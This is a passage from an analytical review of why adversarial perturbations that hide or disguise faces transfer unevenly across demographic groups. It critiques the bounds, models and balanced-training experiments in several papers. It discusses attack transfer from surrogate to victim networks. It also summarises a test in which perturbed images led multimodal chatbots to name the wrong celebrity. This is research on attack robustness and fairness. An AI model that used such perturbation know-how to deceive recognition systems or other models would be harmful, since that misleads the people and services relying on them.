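$$r_f = \|f(x+\alpha\delta)-c_f\|-\|f(x)-c_f\|,$$

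and $r_g$ is the same quantity on the victim. If the two networks' embeddings of the same picture never differ by more than ω, then

$$r_g \ge r_f - 4\omega.$$

The factor is 4 because $r_g$ contains two distances, each of which depends on a picture and a centroid. Replacing the victim's embeddings with the surrogate's can change each distance by up to ω for the picture and another ω for the centroid. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that a perturbation transfers if it moves the embedding on the surrogate by more than 4ω. The last line of their derivation, which uses an upper limit Δ on the disagreement, omits the factor of 4.

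They do not apply the inequality to demographic groups, but it extends to them easily. Write $\omega_k$ for the largest disagreement between the networks on faces from group *k*, which gives

$$r_g \ge r_f - 4\omega_k.$$

Suppose a perturbation moves the embedding by 0.8 on the surrogate, and the networks disagree by at most 0.1 on majority faces and 0.3 on minority faces. The embedding of a majority face then moves at least 0.4 away from its centroid on the victim. For a minority face the lower limit is −0.4, so the inequality doesn't guarantee any movement away from the centroid.

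Even when the guarantee applies, the inequality gives only a lower bound, so minority perturbations could transfer well despite a large $\omega_k$. Also, a positive $r_g$ means only that the altered face is farther from its owner's centroid than before, so the victim may still recognise the owner.

Explaining failed transfer by disagreement between the networks also risks circular reasoning. If a perturbation moves the embedding on the surrogate but not on the victim, the inequality implies that the networks disagree by at least $r_f/4$ somewhere, so a failed transfer is always evidence of such disagreement, whatever caused it. To support the training-data explanation, researchers would have to show that the networks disagree more about minority faces before anyone perturbs them.

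The inequality has a more basic problem. It subtracts one network's embedding from the other's, which makes sense only if both lie in the same space. In the example Chandrasekaran and colleagues use, the surrogate's embeddings have 128 numbers and the victim's have 512, so the difference is undefined. Their plot shows that amplification moves the embeddings further on both networks, averaged over five pictures. This is evidence of transfer, but it doesn't test the inequality.

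Giving all embeddings the same length would not solve the problem. Training depends on the distances or angles between embeddings, not on their absolute positions, so two networks can arrange faces identically but in different orientations. Suppose the victim's embedding is always the surrogate's with every sign reversed. Distances between faces are then the same on both networks, and every perturbation transfers perfectly. But if the embeddings have length one, the disagreement is 2 for every picture, and the inequality guarantees only that $r_g$ is at least $r_f - 8$.

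Aligning the two spaces first would repair the argument. Let *Q* be a map that preserves distances and takes the surrogate's space into the victim's, which must have at least as many dimensions. The proof still works if ω is the largest value of

$$\|g(x)-Qf(x)\|$$

over the pictures and reference photographs involved. Researchers could choose the *Q* that makes the disagreement as small as possible, separately for each group so that the majority does not determine the alignment for everybody. If the remaining disagreement were larger for minority groups, this would support the claim that networks represent their faces in different ways. The test needs only two open networks and unaltered photographs of similar quality from each group.

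### A model with two groups

Real recognition networks are too complicated to analyse exactly, so Rosenberg and colleagues model the network as principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. In their model, random points represent people and photographs.

The people belong to a minority group *a* or a majority group *b*. The group averages $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ have length one and point in opposite directions. Individual people follow a normal distribution around their group's average, and each person's photographs follow another around that person. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$ describe how the people in each group vary, and the model assumes that

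$$\Sigma_a = \gamma\,\Sigma_b, \qquad 0<\gamma\le 1.$$

The ratio γ represents imbalance in the training data. At γ = 1, sampling is even and both groups vary equally, but when γ is close to zero, the minority is badly undersampled and its members lie close together.

Rosenberg and colleagues then define a relative projection distance, which is the length of the part of a photograph that PCA discards, divided by the total variance of the person's group. According to their proposition, if $\mu_a$ and $\Sigma_a$ stay fixed, this distance increases for minority photographs as γ approaches zero. With $\Sigma_a$ fixed, the majority becomes more varied as γ shrinks, so PCA increasingly follows the majority's variation. They conclude that networks represent minorities poorly and therefore have trouble telling their members apart.

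The definition produces part of this result because it divides a length by a variance. In the simulation with γ = 1/100, the minority's variance is a hundredth of the majority's, so its members spread out a tenth as far. If PCA discards the same fraction of both groups' spread, the discarded part is a tenth as long for the minority, but the formula divides it by a variance a hundredth as large, so the relative distance is ten times larger. Dividing by the standard deviation would remove this effect.

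The model also gives a limit on how far a perturbation can move a face towards the other group's average before the face fits that group better than its own. A case with a single dimension shows how this works. Put the minority's average at −1 and the majority's at +1, and let the majority's variance be 0.25. With γ = 0.25, the minority's variance is 0.0625. A face at position *z* fits both groups equally well where the two densities are equal:

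$$\frac{1}{0.25}\,e^{-(z+1)^2/0.125}=\frac{1}{0.5}\,e^{-(z-1)^2/0.5}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $6z^2+20z+6=\ln 2$, whose solution between the two averages is *z* ≈ −0.29. An average minority face therefore leaves its group after a shift of 0.71, while an average majority face leaves after a shift of 1.29. If the variances were equal, both shifts would be 1. With the simulation's γ of 1/100, the shift for the minority face falls to 0.21.

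The formula that Rosenberg and colleagues print implies that the average minority face stays in its group for any shift below 2.0, but the face actually leaves at 0.71. The formula seems to swap the positions of the face and the majority's average. With the two swapped back, it gives 0.67, which is correct for the slightly simplified densities in the derivation. Their qualitative conclusion, that a smaller γ makes it easier to push a minority face out of its group, still holds.

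### From easy attacks to failed ones

Rosenberg and colleagues use the perturbation norm to explain how some attacks can fail on minority faces even though the model makes those faces easier to attack. An easy attack on the surrogate can leave a perturbation too small to work on the victim.

For example, if the victim in the worked case has equal variances, its border between the groups lies at 0. An attack that stops at the surrogate's border moves the average minority face from −1 to −0.29. The victim still classifies that face as minority, so the attack fails. The average majority face moves from +1 to −0.29 and easily crosses the victim's border.

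In this example, the attacker could fix the problem by amplifying the minority perturbation by a factor of 1.41. If small norms were the only obstacle, modest amplification should generally be enough. But *Face-Off* reported that perturbations of some minority identities failed even when heavily amplified. Small norms may explain many failures in the later experiments by Rosenberg's team, but they are a poor explanation for the failures reported in *Face-Off*.

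The model's treatment of imbalance is also doubtful. Drawing fewer people from a group does not by itself make them more alike. If a group's true variance is σ², the average squared distance of *n* randomly drawn people from their own average has expected value

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2.$$

For 307 people, this is only 0.3% below the true variance. A sample could vary much less if it came from a narrow part of the group, for example if nearly all the Asian people in a collection were actors from one country. Adding more people of the same kind would not solve that problem, because it would come from how people were selected rather than how many there were.

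The simulation compares γ = 1/100 with γ = 1 but uses 2,500 examples from each group in both cases, so γ does not really measure how many examples each group has. The model has a separate parameter for each group's share of the data, but that parameter does not affect the limit on perturbations.

A shortage of minority people in the training data could still make their embeddings more compact if the network failed to learn the features that distinguish them. PCA can show this effect, but not if $\Sigma_a$ is a multiple of $\Sigma_b$, because both groups then vary in the same directions. Suppose instead that minority people differ from one another only in one direction and majority people only in another, each with variance 1. If the minority makes up 10% of the data and we ignore the difference between the group averages, the pooled variance is 0.1 in the minority's direction and 0.9 in the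 majority's. PCA with one component keeps the majority's direction and places all minority people at the same point. In this example the imbalance causes the compactness, whereas the original model assumes it.

### Adding a second network

Rosenberg and colleagues model only one network, so their model can't describe transfer between networks. Adding a second network, which they don't do, would be a natural way to test whether a shortage of people in the training data could make two networks respond to different changes.

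Suppose the members of a group differ mainly along one direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 6 along it and 1 along every other direction. The surrogate and the victim each estimate the main direction by applying PCA to their own random sample of *n* people from the group. By a standard result for large samples, the squared cosine of the angle between an estimate and the true direction is about

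$$\frac{1-c/25}{1+c/5}, \qquad c=\frac{1000}{n},$$

as long as *n* is greater than 40. If the samples are independent, the errors of the two estimates are almost at right angles. The cosine of the angle between the estimates is then also about equal to this expression. It gives the fraction of a perturbation along the surrogate's direction that has an effect on the victim.

The fraction is 0.97 with 8,450 people per sample, about the number of White people in CASIA, and 0.33 with 160, about the number of Indian people. The perturbations have the same norm in both cases, so here the smaller group is at a disadvantage even if the experimenter controls for norm. The attacker would have to triple the minority perturbation to compensate.

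This toy model supports the training-data explanation only under particular conditions. If both networks learn from the same 160 people, their estimates coincide and the perturbation transfers completely, even though both estimates are far from the true direction. The disadvantage also depends on the number of people, not their share. With 14,500 people, as in the estimate for Black people in MS-Celeb-1M, the fraction is 0.98. The model also assumes that a network learns about a group only from its own members. Real networks learn many features from everybody, which should reduce the disadvantage for groups that vary in similar ways to the majority.

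### How steeply networks respond

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for effects of imbalance in small but real neural networks. They trained the networks on 600 people, with either equal or unequal numbers from the demographic groups. They then estimated local Lipschitz constants, which measure the most an output can change per unit of pixel change near a given picture. Exact values are hard to compute, so they used two algorithms, Fast-Lin and RecurJac, that calculate upper limits.

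The largest limits in each group were two to three times higher in the networks trained on unequal numbers. In those networks, people from minority groups had higher limits than people from the majority. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that networks generalise worse for groups that are rare in the training data and are less robust to perturbations of those groups' faces. They suggest this may contribute to the low success rates for Black faces on commercial services.

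The measurements test imbalance more directly than the Gaussian model does, because the number of people actually changes. But an upper limit can be far above the true value, so a higher limit does not prove that the network responds more steeply. The team also calculated the limits for training pictures, while users would perturb pictures outside the training set. The largest limits rose in every group, so unequal sampling seems to have made the networks less stable for the majority too.

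Even if the limits reflect real differences, their effect on transfer depends on both the surrogate and victim networks. If both respond twice as steeply to changes in minority faces, the attack needs only half the norm on the surrogate, but the victim responds twice as strongly, so the two effects cancel. Minority perturbations are at a disadvantage if the surrogate is steeper than the victim, or if the attack stops early for some other reason. At equal norm, a steeper victim would make minority perturbations more effective, provided the networks respond to the same changes.

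Comparing groups at equal norm therefore helps to separate the two versions of the explanation. The gap should close if minority perturbations fail because they are too small, but remain if they fail because the networks respond to different changes. Kim's team still found a large gap in their equal-norm test, which favours the second version, although the two collections differ in more than race.

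## Experiments that change the training data

If perturbations of minority faces fail because networks were trained on few minority people, training on equal numbers of people from every group should close the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues trained and attacked such networks, and found that some differences between groups shrank while others grew. In their overview, they say that the disparities became smaller, but after the detailed analysis they call balancing "ineffective at mitigating bias in face obfuscation".

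### Balancing by removing people

The team trained three networks with the FaceNet architecture and the same training procedure. They trained the reference network on all 8,631 people in the training part of VGGFace2. For the sex-balanced network, they removed people until 4,866 remained, half of them women. For the race-balanced network, they kept 1,842 people, 307 from each racial group. That would make six groups, although the paper reports results for four.

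Removing people equalises the groups' shares of the data but adds nobody from a minority. Published estimates suggest that VGGFace2 contains between 560 and 1,360 Black people, so the race-balanced network was trained on fewer of them than the reference network was. This kind of balancing should help Black faces if the problem is their small share of the data. If the problem is instead the small number of Black people, balancing won't help them, and the gap can close only because White faces lose their advantage.

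The race-balanced network was also trained on only 21% as many people as the reference network. Separating the effect of balance from that of training-set size would require a third network trained on 1,842 people in VGGFace2's original proportions, which the team does not report. Their tables of attack results by group also omit the reference network, so readers can compare the race-balanced network only with the standard FaceNet, which someone else trained. Any difference between those two could come from balance, training-set size or the details of training.

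### Fairness training

The team's other remedy changes how the network learns without changing the data. It comes from *To be Robust or to be Fair*, in which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied a side effect of adversarial training. In this defence, the trainer repeatedly computes harmful perturbations of the training pictures and teaches the network to classify the perturbed pictures correctly.

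Xu's team used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with equal numbers from ten classes of animals and vehicles. After ordinary training, the network misclassified 11.3% of cats and 1.8% of cars, and an attack raised both error rates to 100%. Adversarial training protected cars, the easier class, far better than cats. The attack then caused errors on 82.7% of cats but only 34.3% of cars, and the error rates on unaltered pictures rose to 34.8% and 6.1%.

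Their remedy splits the error under attack for each class *i* into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(i)=R_{\text{nat}}(i)+R_{\text{bndy}}(i).$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of pictures that the network gets wrong without any perturbation. The boundary error $R_{\text{bndy}}$ is the share that it gets right until somebody perturbs them. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Start with a network that has already gone through adversarial training.
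2. Measure both errors for every class on pictures held back from training.
3. Compare each class with the average over all classes. If its error exceeds the average by more than a tolerance τ, give that error more weight in training, in proportion to the excess.
4. Train the network with the new weights, and repeat from step 2 until every class is within the tolerance.

For example, the worst class on CIFAR-10 had a natural error of 33.8%, compared with an average of 15.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points above the average, that class exceeds the limit by 13.3 points, and its weight rises accordingly.

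Extra weight helped little with the boundary error, because the network reduced that error by making more mistakes on unaltered pictures of the same class. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second method, which trains the weak classes against larger perturbations. With both methods, the worst class's error under attack fell from 82.7% to 69.5%, while the average error on unaltered pictures rose from 15.5% to 17.0%.

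*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) presents a method intended to balance the classes both as sources and as targets of attacks, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still describes the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfactory.

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so classes can differ in robustness even when none has less data than the others. However, the finding applies only to networks with this defence, because the ordinary networks had no robustness in any class.

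When Rosenberg's team applied the procedure to faces, they treated each person as a class. The procedure therefore uses no race or sex labels, and it helps a demographic group only to the extent that the group's members are among the people on whom the network performs worst.

### Clusters and matching accuracy

In t-SNE plots, the fairness-trained network seemed to mix the groups. One cluster of women remained, but many women were scattered among the men. The balanced networks' clusters looked more separate than the fairness-trained network's.

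Such plots don't show distances reliably, and the team's matching test gives a different result. The team repeated the test it had run on the standard FaceNet, but allowed a false match rate of 5% instead of 0.1%, so the threshold depends less on a few pairs. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in the share of same-person pairs matched when all pairs come from one group. A larger drop indicates tighter clustering. The balanced column uses the sex-balanced network for the first two rows and the race-balanced network for the others.

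| Group | Reference network | Balanced network | Fairness-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Female | 7.1 | 4.4 | 12.3 |
| White | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Asian | 5.7 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| Black | 13.5 | 11.0 | 15.5 |

By this measure, balancing somewhat loosened the clusters of women, Asian people and Black people, and fairness training tightened them. The network whose plot looked the most mixed had the largest losses for all three groups.

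Balancing also removed the difference in accuracy between White and Black faces. With strangers from the same group, the reference network matched 91.6% of White same-person pairs and 85.7% of Black ones. The race-balanced network matched 87.2% and 87.3%. The gap closed mostly because accuracy on White faces fell by 4.5 points, while accuracy on Black faces rose by 1.6.

### Perturbation norms

The next table compares the perturbation norms for same-group and different-group targets. It converts the p-values for the retrained networks into rough differences in standard deviations, using the same assumption as for the standard network.

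| Source group | Standard network | Balanced network | Fairness-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.29 | 0.13 | not significant |
| Female | 0.30 | 0.11 | not significant |
| Asian | 0.10 | not significant | not significant |
| White | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Black, Indian | not significant | not significant | not significant |

Rosenberg and colleagues report less disparity after fairness training, and this holds for every group except White people. For White sources, the p-value fell from 0.0018 on the standard network to about 10⁻⁷⁷. A larger sample could lower the p-value this much even if the real difference stayed the same, but it would have to be about 36 times as large. The researchers do not state in the text whether same-race or other-race targets needed the larger perturbations on the new networks.

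The average norm still differed between source groups, with p-values of at most about 10⁻⁴⁴ for the balanced networks and 10⁻⁹⁰ for the fairness-trained one. If unequal norms explain part of the unequal transfer, neither remedy removed that cause.

### Who was still recognised

White faces matched their intended targets more often than faces of any other race on both the race-balanced and the fairness-trained network. Women's faces matched their targets more often than men's on the sex-balanced network, but less often on the standard network. The team could not explain this reversal.

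The results for hiding people are more lopsided. The table shows the percentage of altered faces that were still nearest to their owner's centroid when the target came from the source's own group. The team tested each perturbation on the network used to compute it. The last column shows how often the fairness-trained network recognised unaltered photographs.

| Source group | Standard | Race-balanced | Sex-balanced | Fairness-trained | Fairness-trained, unaltered photographs |
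|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 72.4 | 90.9 | 86.9 | 68.8 | 55.3 |
| Female | 66.8 | 88.5 | 73.7 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| White | 70.6 | 89.7 | 79.9 | 67.7 | 56.0 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 83.6 | 75.4 | 59.0 | 60.9 |
| Black | 78.5 | 99.97 | 99.8 | 87.1 | 67.6 |
| Indian | 89.6 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 93.9 | 88.6 |

On the race-balanced network, the attack hid about one White face in ten but only about one Black face in 3,600. The gap between the two groups grew from 7.9 percentage points on the standard network to 10.3, although the race-balanced network recognised White and Black people about equally well. The gap between White and Indian faces narrowed from 19 points to 8. The gap between the sexes grew from 5.6 points on the standard network to 13.3 on the network balanced by sex.

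The race-balanced network was harder to attack for every group, which balance alone does not explain. On both balanced networks, the target's group also made almost no difference. The rates for targets from other groups differ from those in the table by at most 0.1 points, compared with up to four points on the standard network. The attack stopping before it moved the faces far towards their targets would explain this, and its printed stopping condition would allow that. The figures may therefore partly reflect when the attack stops on each network.

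The column for fairness training is even harder to interpret. The network recognised only 56.0% of unaltered White faces but 67.7% of altered ones. An attack is unlikely to make people easier to recognise, so the two tests probably used different people or photographs. This network may have been unable to recognise many of the people the attack appears to have hidden, even before their photographs were altered.

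Its matching accuracy had dropped by only one to four points for most groups, but matching is a much easier test. A false match rate of 5% allows almost 290 wrong matches among the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, whereas a nearest-centroid system fails if even one stranger is closer.

### Equal shares and unequal recognition

Other researchers have varied the training data more systematically, but they measured recognition and did not attack the networks. Gwilliam and colleagues compared training sets with 89 different racial mixes. Each set had 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person, so neither number could explain the differences in recognition.

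With equal shares, their ArcFace network was 80.7% accurate on Caucasian faces, 75.3% on Indian faces and 71.7% on both African and Asian faces. Raising the African share to 30% and lowering the others equally left the average accuracy at 74.8% and reduced the variance between the groups from 13.5 to 8.2. Part of that drop may be due to chance, because some very similar mixes gave different results. A training set with 83 fewer African people and 84 more Indian people had a variance of 12.2. But several other mixes with extra African faces also had lower variance than equal shares.

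Networks trained on a single group show more clearly that training on a group's own members does not always give the highest accuracy for that group. Each network was trained on 7,000 people from one group, and the table gives the accuracy of ArcFace in percent on each group of test faces.

| Trained on | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
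| Asian | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Caucasian | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Indian | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

The network trained only on Caucasian faces recognised Asian and Indian people better than the networks trained on those groups did. This may be because faces in the Asian and Indian training photos usually fill more of the frame than faces in the test photos, which isn't true of the other two groups. Training on African faces instead of Caucasian ones did improve recognition of African faces, by 14 points. A shortage of Black people in the data is therefore a more plausible cause of poor representation than a shortage of Asian or Indian people.

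Gwilliam's team also compared two ways of adding 12,500 photographs to one group's data. They added either five photographs of each of 2,500 people already in the collection or ten photographs of each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of existing people improved accuracy more in all but one comparison. The number of people in a group may therefore matter less than the training-data explanation implies, at least for accuracy.

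In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) varied the proportion of men in the training data from zero to 100%, always using 3,967 people and 70,000 photographs. They trained six kinds of network and tested them on equal numbers of women and men. With balanced training data, women's error rate was still 1.5 to 1.6 times men's. The two rates were roughly equal only when men made up about 10% of the training data.

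That equality came from a drop in accuracy for men. In one of the networks, accuracy for men fell from 91.3% with equal numbers of men and women in the training data to 85.6% with 10% men, while accuracy for women stayed at about 86%. The first women added to the data had the largest effect, raising accuracy for women in the same network from 74.8% with none to 81.4% with 10%. It was 86.3% with half and 86.8% with only women. If attack transfer behaves like accuracy, a group that makes up 15% of a large collection should have only a mild disadvantage.

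Cherepanova and colleagues also found that the gender balance of the reference collection can hide the harm from being a minority in the training data. Networks mostly confuse people of the same gender, so the minority gender in the reference collection has an advantage. When one network was trained on data that was 90% male, its error rate for women was 2.7 times that for men with a balanced reference collection, but only 1.5 times with a collection that was also 90% male.

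The same effect could distort the results of attacks. Labeled Faces in the Wild contains few Black or Indian people, so when an attack moves a Black or Indian person's image away from that person's centroid, there are fewer similar people nearby to mistake it for. The image would then be matched to the correct person more often, regardless of the network's training data. Rosenberg's team balanced the training data but still tested on this collection.

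### Differences without different data

Some bias remains even without training data. Cherepanova's team tested networks with random, untrained parameters on a reference collection balanced by gender, and the networks still identified men more accurately than women. Features of the photographs or the architecture must have favoured men, although the experiment does not show which.

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, held the data constant and changed the architecture. They trained 29 architectures in 355 runs on gender-balanced versions of VGGFace2 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For each test picture, they counted how many pictures of other people lay closer to it than the nearest picture of the same person. They then measured unfairness by comparing the average counts for women and men. This disparity varied considerably between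 networks and was only weakly related to overall accuracy. Among networks with an error rate below 30%, the correlation was 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2.

The team then used a program to search through 729 variants of one architecture, together with different loss functions and training settings, for networks that were both accurate and fair. On VGGFace2, the best variant was slightly fairer than the architecture on which they had based the search, with a disparity of 0.23 rather than 0.27, but its error rate was slightly higher, at 3.66% rather than 3.56%.

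The effect on the embeddings was larger. A classifier could identify gender from the last layer of the original networks with 86% to 91% accuracy, but with only 70% accuracy from the last layer of the new network. These results support the claim that architecture and training settings affect how much bias a network acquires from the same data, which is weaker than Dooley and colleagues' conclusion that bias is inherent in architectures.

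Two services could therefore learn from identical photographs and still embed women and men differently. A perturbation might then fail on one service for reasons that balancing the training data would not remove. Nobody has yet tested whether the fairer architectures change how well perturbations transfer.

### Balancing both networks

Rosenberg and colleagues restricted their main analysis of both remedies to white-box attacks, which don't test whether perturbations transfer to other networks. Perturbations made on the balanced networks failed almost completely against the standard FaceNet, but that victim was not trained on the balanced data, so this result doesn't settle the question either. No experiment used a surrogate and a separate victim that were both trained on balanced data.

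Such an experiment is possible without shrinking the data as much. Researchers could split BUPT-Balancedface into two halves with no people in common and train the surrogate on one half and the victim on the other. Each network would then learn from 3,500 people per group, or 14,000 in total, which is more people than VGGFace2 contains.

For comparison, they could train a second pair of networks on 3,500 Caucasian people and 390 from each other group, which is roughly as unbalanced as the usual collections. A third pair could use the same total number of people as the second, divided equally among the groups. If perturbations of Black faces fail because the data include too few Black people, the gap between Black and White faces at equal norm should be large in the unbalanced pair and much smaller in both balanced pairs. If the gap shrank only with 3,500 people per group, that would suggest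 the cause is the number of people rather than their share.

Synthetic faces could in principle enlarge the minority groups further. Rosenberg's (2024) dissertation, *Empirically and Theoretically Understanding Machine Learning Fairness through Face Recognition*, derives mathematical bounds that link a model's performance to how well its training data represent each subset of interest, and finds synthetic data partly useful for improving that representation. However, it illustrates these bounds with UCI Adult, a standard dataset of personal records, not with face recognition. It is unknown whether training on generated faces would make two networks respond to the same features of real faces. If both were trained on images from the same generator, they might instead respond to artifacts of that generator, and perturbations could transfer between them without transferring to a commercial service.

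## Other explanations for the failures

Balancing the training data did not remove the differences between groups, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that unbalanced data only partly explain them. The remaining causes, they write, "are yet to be discovered". The experiments suggest several possibilities. Some would lower attack success rates for minority faces even if every network had been trained on balanced data. Others are consequences of the unbalanced data that would in turn lower those rates.

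### Who was paired with whom

Only two of the ten celebrities in Face-Off's parameter tests, Barack Obama and Morgan Freeman, are Black. Among its nine targets, a White source therefore had seven of the same race, and a Black source had only one. Suppose a targeted attack succeeds with probability *p* when the target has the same race as the source and *q* when the target does not. The average success rates are then

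$$\text{White sources: } \frac{7p+2q}{9}, \qquad \text{Black sources: } \frac{p+8q}{9}.$$

The gap between the success rates for White and Black sources is two thirds of *p* − *q*. If *p* = 60% and *q* = 30%, White sources succeed 53% of the time and Black sources 33%, even though the source's race makes no difference in itself. The racial mix was slightly more even among the six celebrities in the top-three test on commercial services, where a White source had three same-race targets out of five and a Black source had one out of five.

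Pairing could therefore have misled the Face-Off team, but probably not by much. In the later experiment on FaceNet, sharing a race changed the perturbation norm by about a tenth of a standard deviation at most, so *p* and *q* were probably close. An unfavourable mix of targets also lowers an average without making the attack fail against every target. Chandrasekaran and colleagues usually counted an attack on the services as successful if the service no longer recognised the source, and an unfavourable mix should not have prevented that. On FaceNet, most groups were slightly harder to recognise when the target was of another race than when the target was of the same race.

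Rosenberg and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every race the same number of same-race targets and reporting results for same-race and other-race targets separately. A small part of the problem remains only in their other-race comparison, because White sources had only minority targets, while a third of the targets for Black sources were White.

The chatbot test in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* rules out pairing as the explanation more directly. Three of its ten celebrities were White and three were Black, so a source from either group had two same-race targets out of nine. The paper also reports results by pairing, and attacks from one Black celebrity to another did badly too. If each of the four models answered once per picture, at most seven of the 24 answers for these pairs named the target, compared with 15 of 24 for pairs of White celebrities. Attacks did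 not need a shared race or gender to succeed, since those between White and South Asian celebrities worked well, and the two South Asian celebrities were easily mistaken for each other although one is a woman and the other a man.

*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) gives another reason not to put too much weight on whether two faces share a race or gender. A MasterFace is a single face that a recognition system matches with many different people. The ones made for Amazon's face comparison service look like White men, yet the service matched them with women and people who are not White. These faces were selected because they match many people, so they don't show how easily an ordinary White man could pass as a Black woman. The paper relates their appearance to the attack's starting images, which come from a large collection of faces from the web. Such collections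 often contain more White and male faces than others.

The way sources are paired with targets could also explain the failures, without biased training data, because it requires only some clustering of the embeddings, which nearly every network has. It is also the easiest alternative to rule out, by giving every source the same mix of targets.

### Perturbation size

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that attacks on majority faces worked better on other networks partly because the perturbations were larger. An attack that stops as soon as it succeeds on the surrogate network makes smaller perturbations to faces that are easy to alter.

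To see whether size is a cause in its own right, let *m* be the distance by which the attack moves the embedding on the surrogate *f* before it stops. The perturbation norm is then roughly *m* divided by the steepness of the surrogate's response. Putting this into the earlier approximation for the victim *g* gives

$$\Delta D_g \approx m\,\frac{\|\nabla D_g(x)\|}{\|\nabla D_f(x)\|}\cos\theta.$$

The effect on the victim network is small if the attack stopped after a short distance, if the surrogate is more sensitive to image changes than the victim, or if the two networks are sensitive to different changes. The first two conditions also make the perturbation small.

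A shortage of minority people in the training data could lead to small perturbations, either by crowding a group's embeddings together or by making the surrogate unstable around its faces. Perturbations could also be small because the target happens to look like the source or because the stopping condition is too easy to meet. Perturbation size is therefore an intermediate step, and biased data is one of several possible causes.

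Comparing groups at equal norm also removes part of the training data's influence, so biased data could still be the original cause even if the gap between groups disappeared.

A gap remained in both tests that imposed equal limits, the one by Kim and colleagues and the one on chatbots. The chatbot attack also ran for the same number of steps on every picture, adjusting the picture at each step to bring it closer to the target. It couldn't stop early on easy faces, so early stopping can't explain why it did poorly with Black celebrities.

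Heavy amplification makes perturbation size a poor explanation for the original remark in *Face-Off*, but it does not fully compensate for stopping an attack early. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that running an attack for more steps also improved transfer. The extra steps can change a perturbation's pattern as well as its strength, while amplification changes only the strength.

### Image quality, lighting and pose

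If one group's photographs are darker, blurrier or taken from worse angles than another's, researchers may mistake the effect of those differences for an effect of race.

In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) measured how such flaws affect recognition. They generated 50,000 artificial faces, labelled them by race and gender with an automatic classifier, and then varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution one at a time. An ArcFace network compared the degraded pictures with a gallery of 167 faces, using the same match threshold throughout. They ran the test 256 times with new samples. In each run, 83 of the 167 search pictures showed somebody in the gallery and 84 did not.

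The two kinds of error behaved differently. False matches were most common near the original quality and generally became rarer as the pictures got worse, although low contrast and excessive brightness could also produce many of them. Missed matches became more common, especially with blur and low resolution. Black people, and Black women above all, tended to have the most false matches, but this disparity shrank as quality fell. Asian and Black women had the most missed matches, and that disparity grew. (The paper's discussion states that false positives also rise with degradation, which contradicts its own results.)

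This experiment involved no attacks, but the two errors are the ones attackers try to cause. An impersonator wants a false match, and someone avoiding recognition wants a missed match. If minority faces appear in worse photographs, impersonating them should fail more often, while avoiding recognition should succeed more often for them.

The chatbot results follow this pattern. The attack rarely produced the intended name when a Black celebrity was involved, yet it hid most of the Black celebrities from at least two of the models. On FaceNet, however, Black and Indian faces were the hardest to hide, which does not fit the pattern. The remark in *Face-Off* does not fit either, if it means that the services still recognised the people shown.

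An older audit also gives some evidence against that remark. In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) tested several commercial systems and found that adversarial inputs made them much more biased against minority groups. If adversarial inputs affect the recognition of individuals in the same way, systems should fail to recognize altered pictures of minority faces more often than altered pictures of White faces.

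The use of artificial faces limits what the degradation experiment can show about real groups. Only 2,298 of the 44,438 usable faces were labelled "Black", and the generator's settings pulled every face towards an average one, which reduces variety. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may produce a narrow range of faces. Geradts found that another generator made the faces in some groups much too similar, which would increase false matches.

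Lighting can also affect perturbation size because many networks first rescale each picture to a standard contrast by dividing its pixel values by their standard deviation. A perturbation δ then acts as δ/*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the original picture. If *s* is 30 for a dim photograph and 60 for a well-lit one, the same perturbation acts twice as strongly on the dim one. With a fixed norm limit, dim photographs would be easier to attack. With an attack that stops at the first success, they would end up with perturbations half as large, which could fail on a victim network that does not rescale its pictures. The same lighting can therefore make a group easier or harder to attack, depending on the attack and on both networks.

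FairFace provides evidence that the photographs themselves affect how well attacks transfer. The calculation from Kim's figures showed that perturbations of its White faces must have transferred far worse than those of White faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild. The cause could be image quality, the presence of children, or some other difference between the collections, but it can't be race. Compression is a less likely cause, since the protection on Azure weakened only slightly when Chandrasekaran and colleagues saved altered pictures in a lossy format.

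Pose is a particular problem in the chatbot test, which used one source photograph per person. If the team also used that photograph when the person was a target, one badly posed photograph would affect four of the six pairs within a group of three. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists both pose and skin tone as possible confounders. An experimenter can photograph everyone from the same angle, but holding skin tone constant would remove part of what distinguishes the groups. A network may also perform poorly on dark skin because of its training data.

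If the test photographs of one group are worse, image quality could explain the failures instead of biased training data. The two explanations overlap if the networks were trained on few photographs of that kind. Two networks may give conflicting results for dim or sideways photographs because such photographs are rare in training, whoever appears in them. That would still be a fault of the training data, but adding well-lit, front-facing photographs of more minority people would not correct it.

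### One threshold for everybody

When a system uses the same match threshold for all groups, such as Black and White people, the threshold has different consequences for groups in which strangers' faces are more similar to begin with. Those consequences depend on the attacker's aim.

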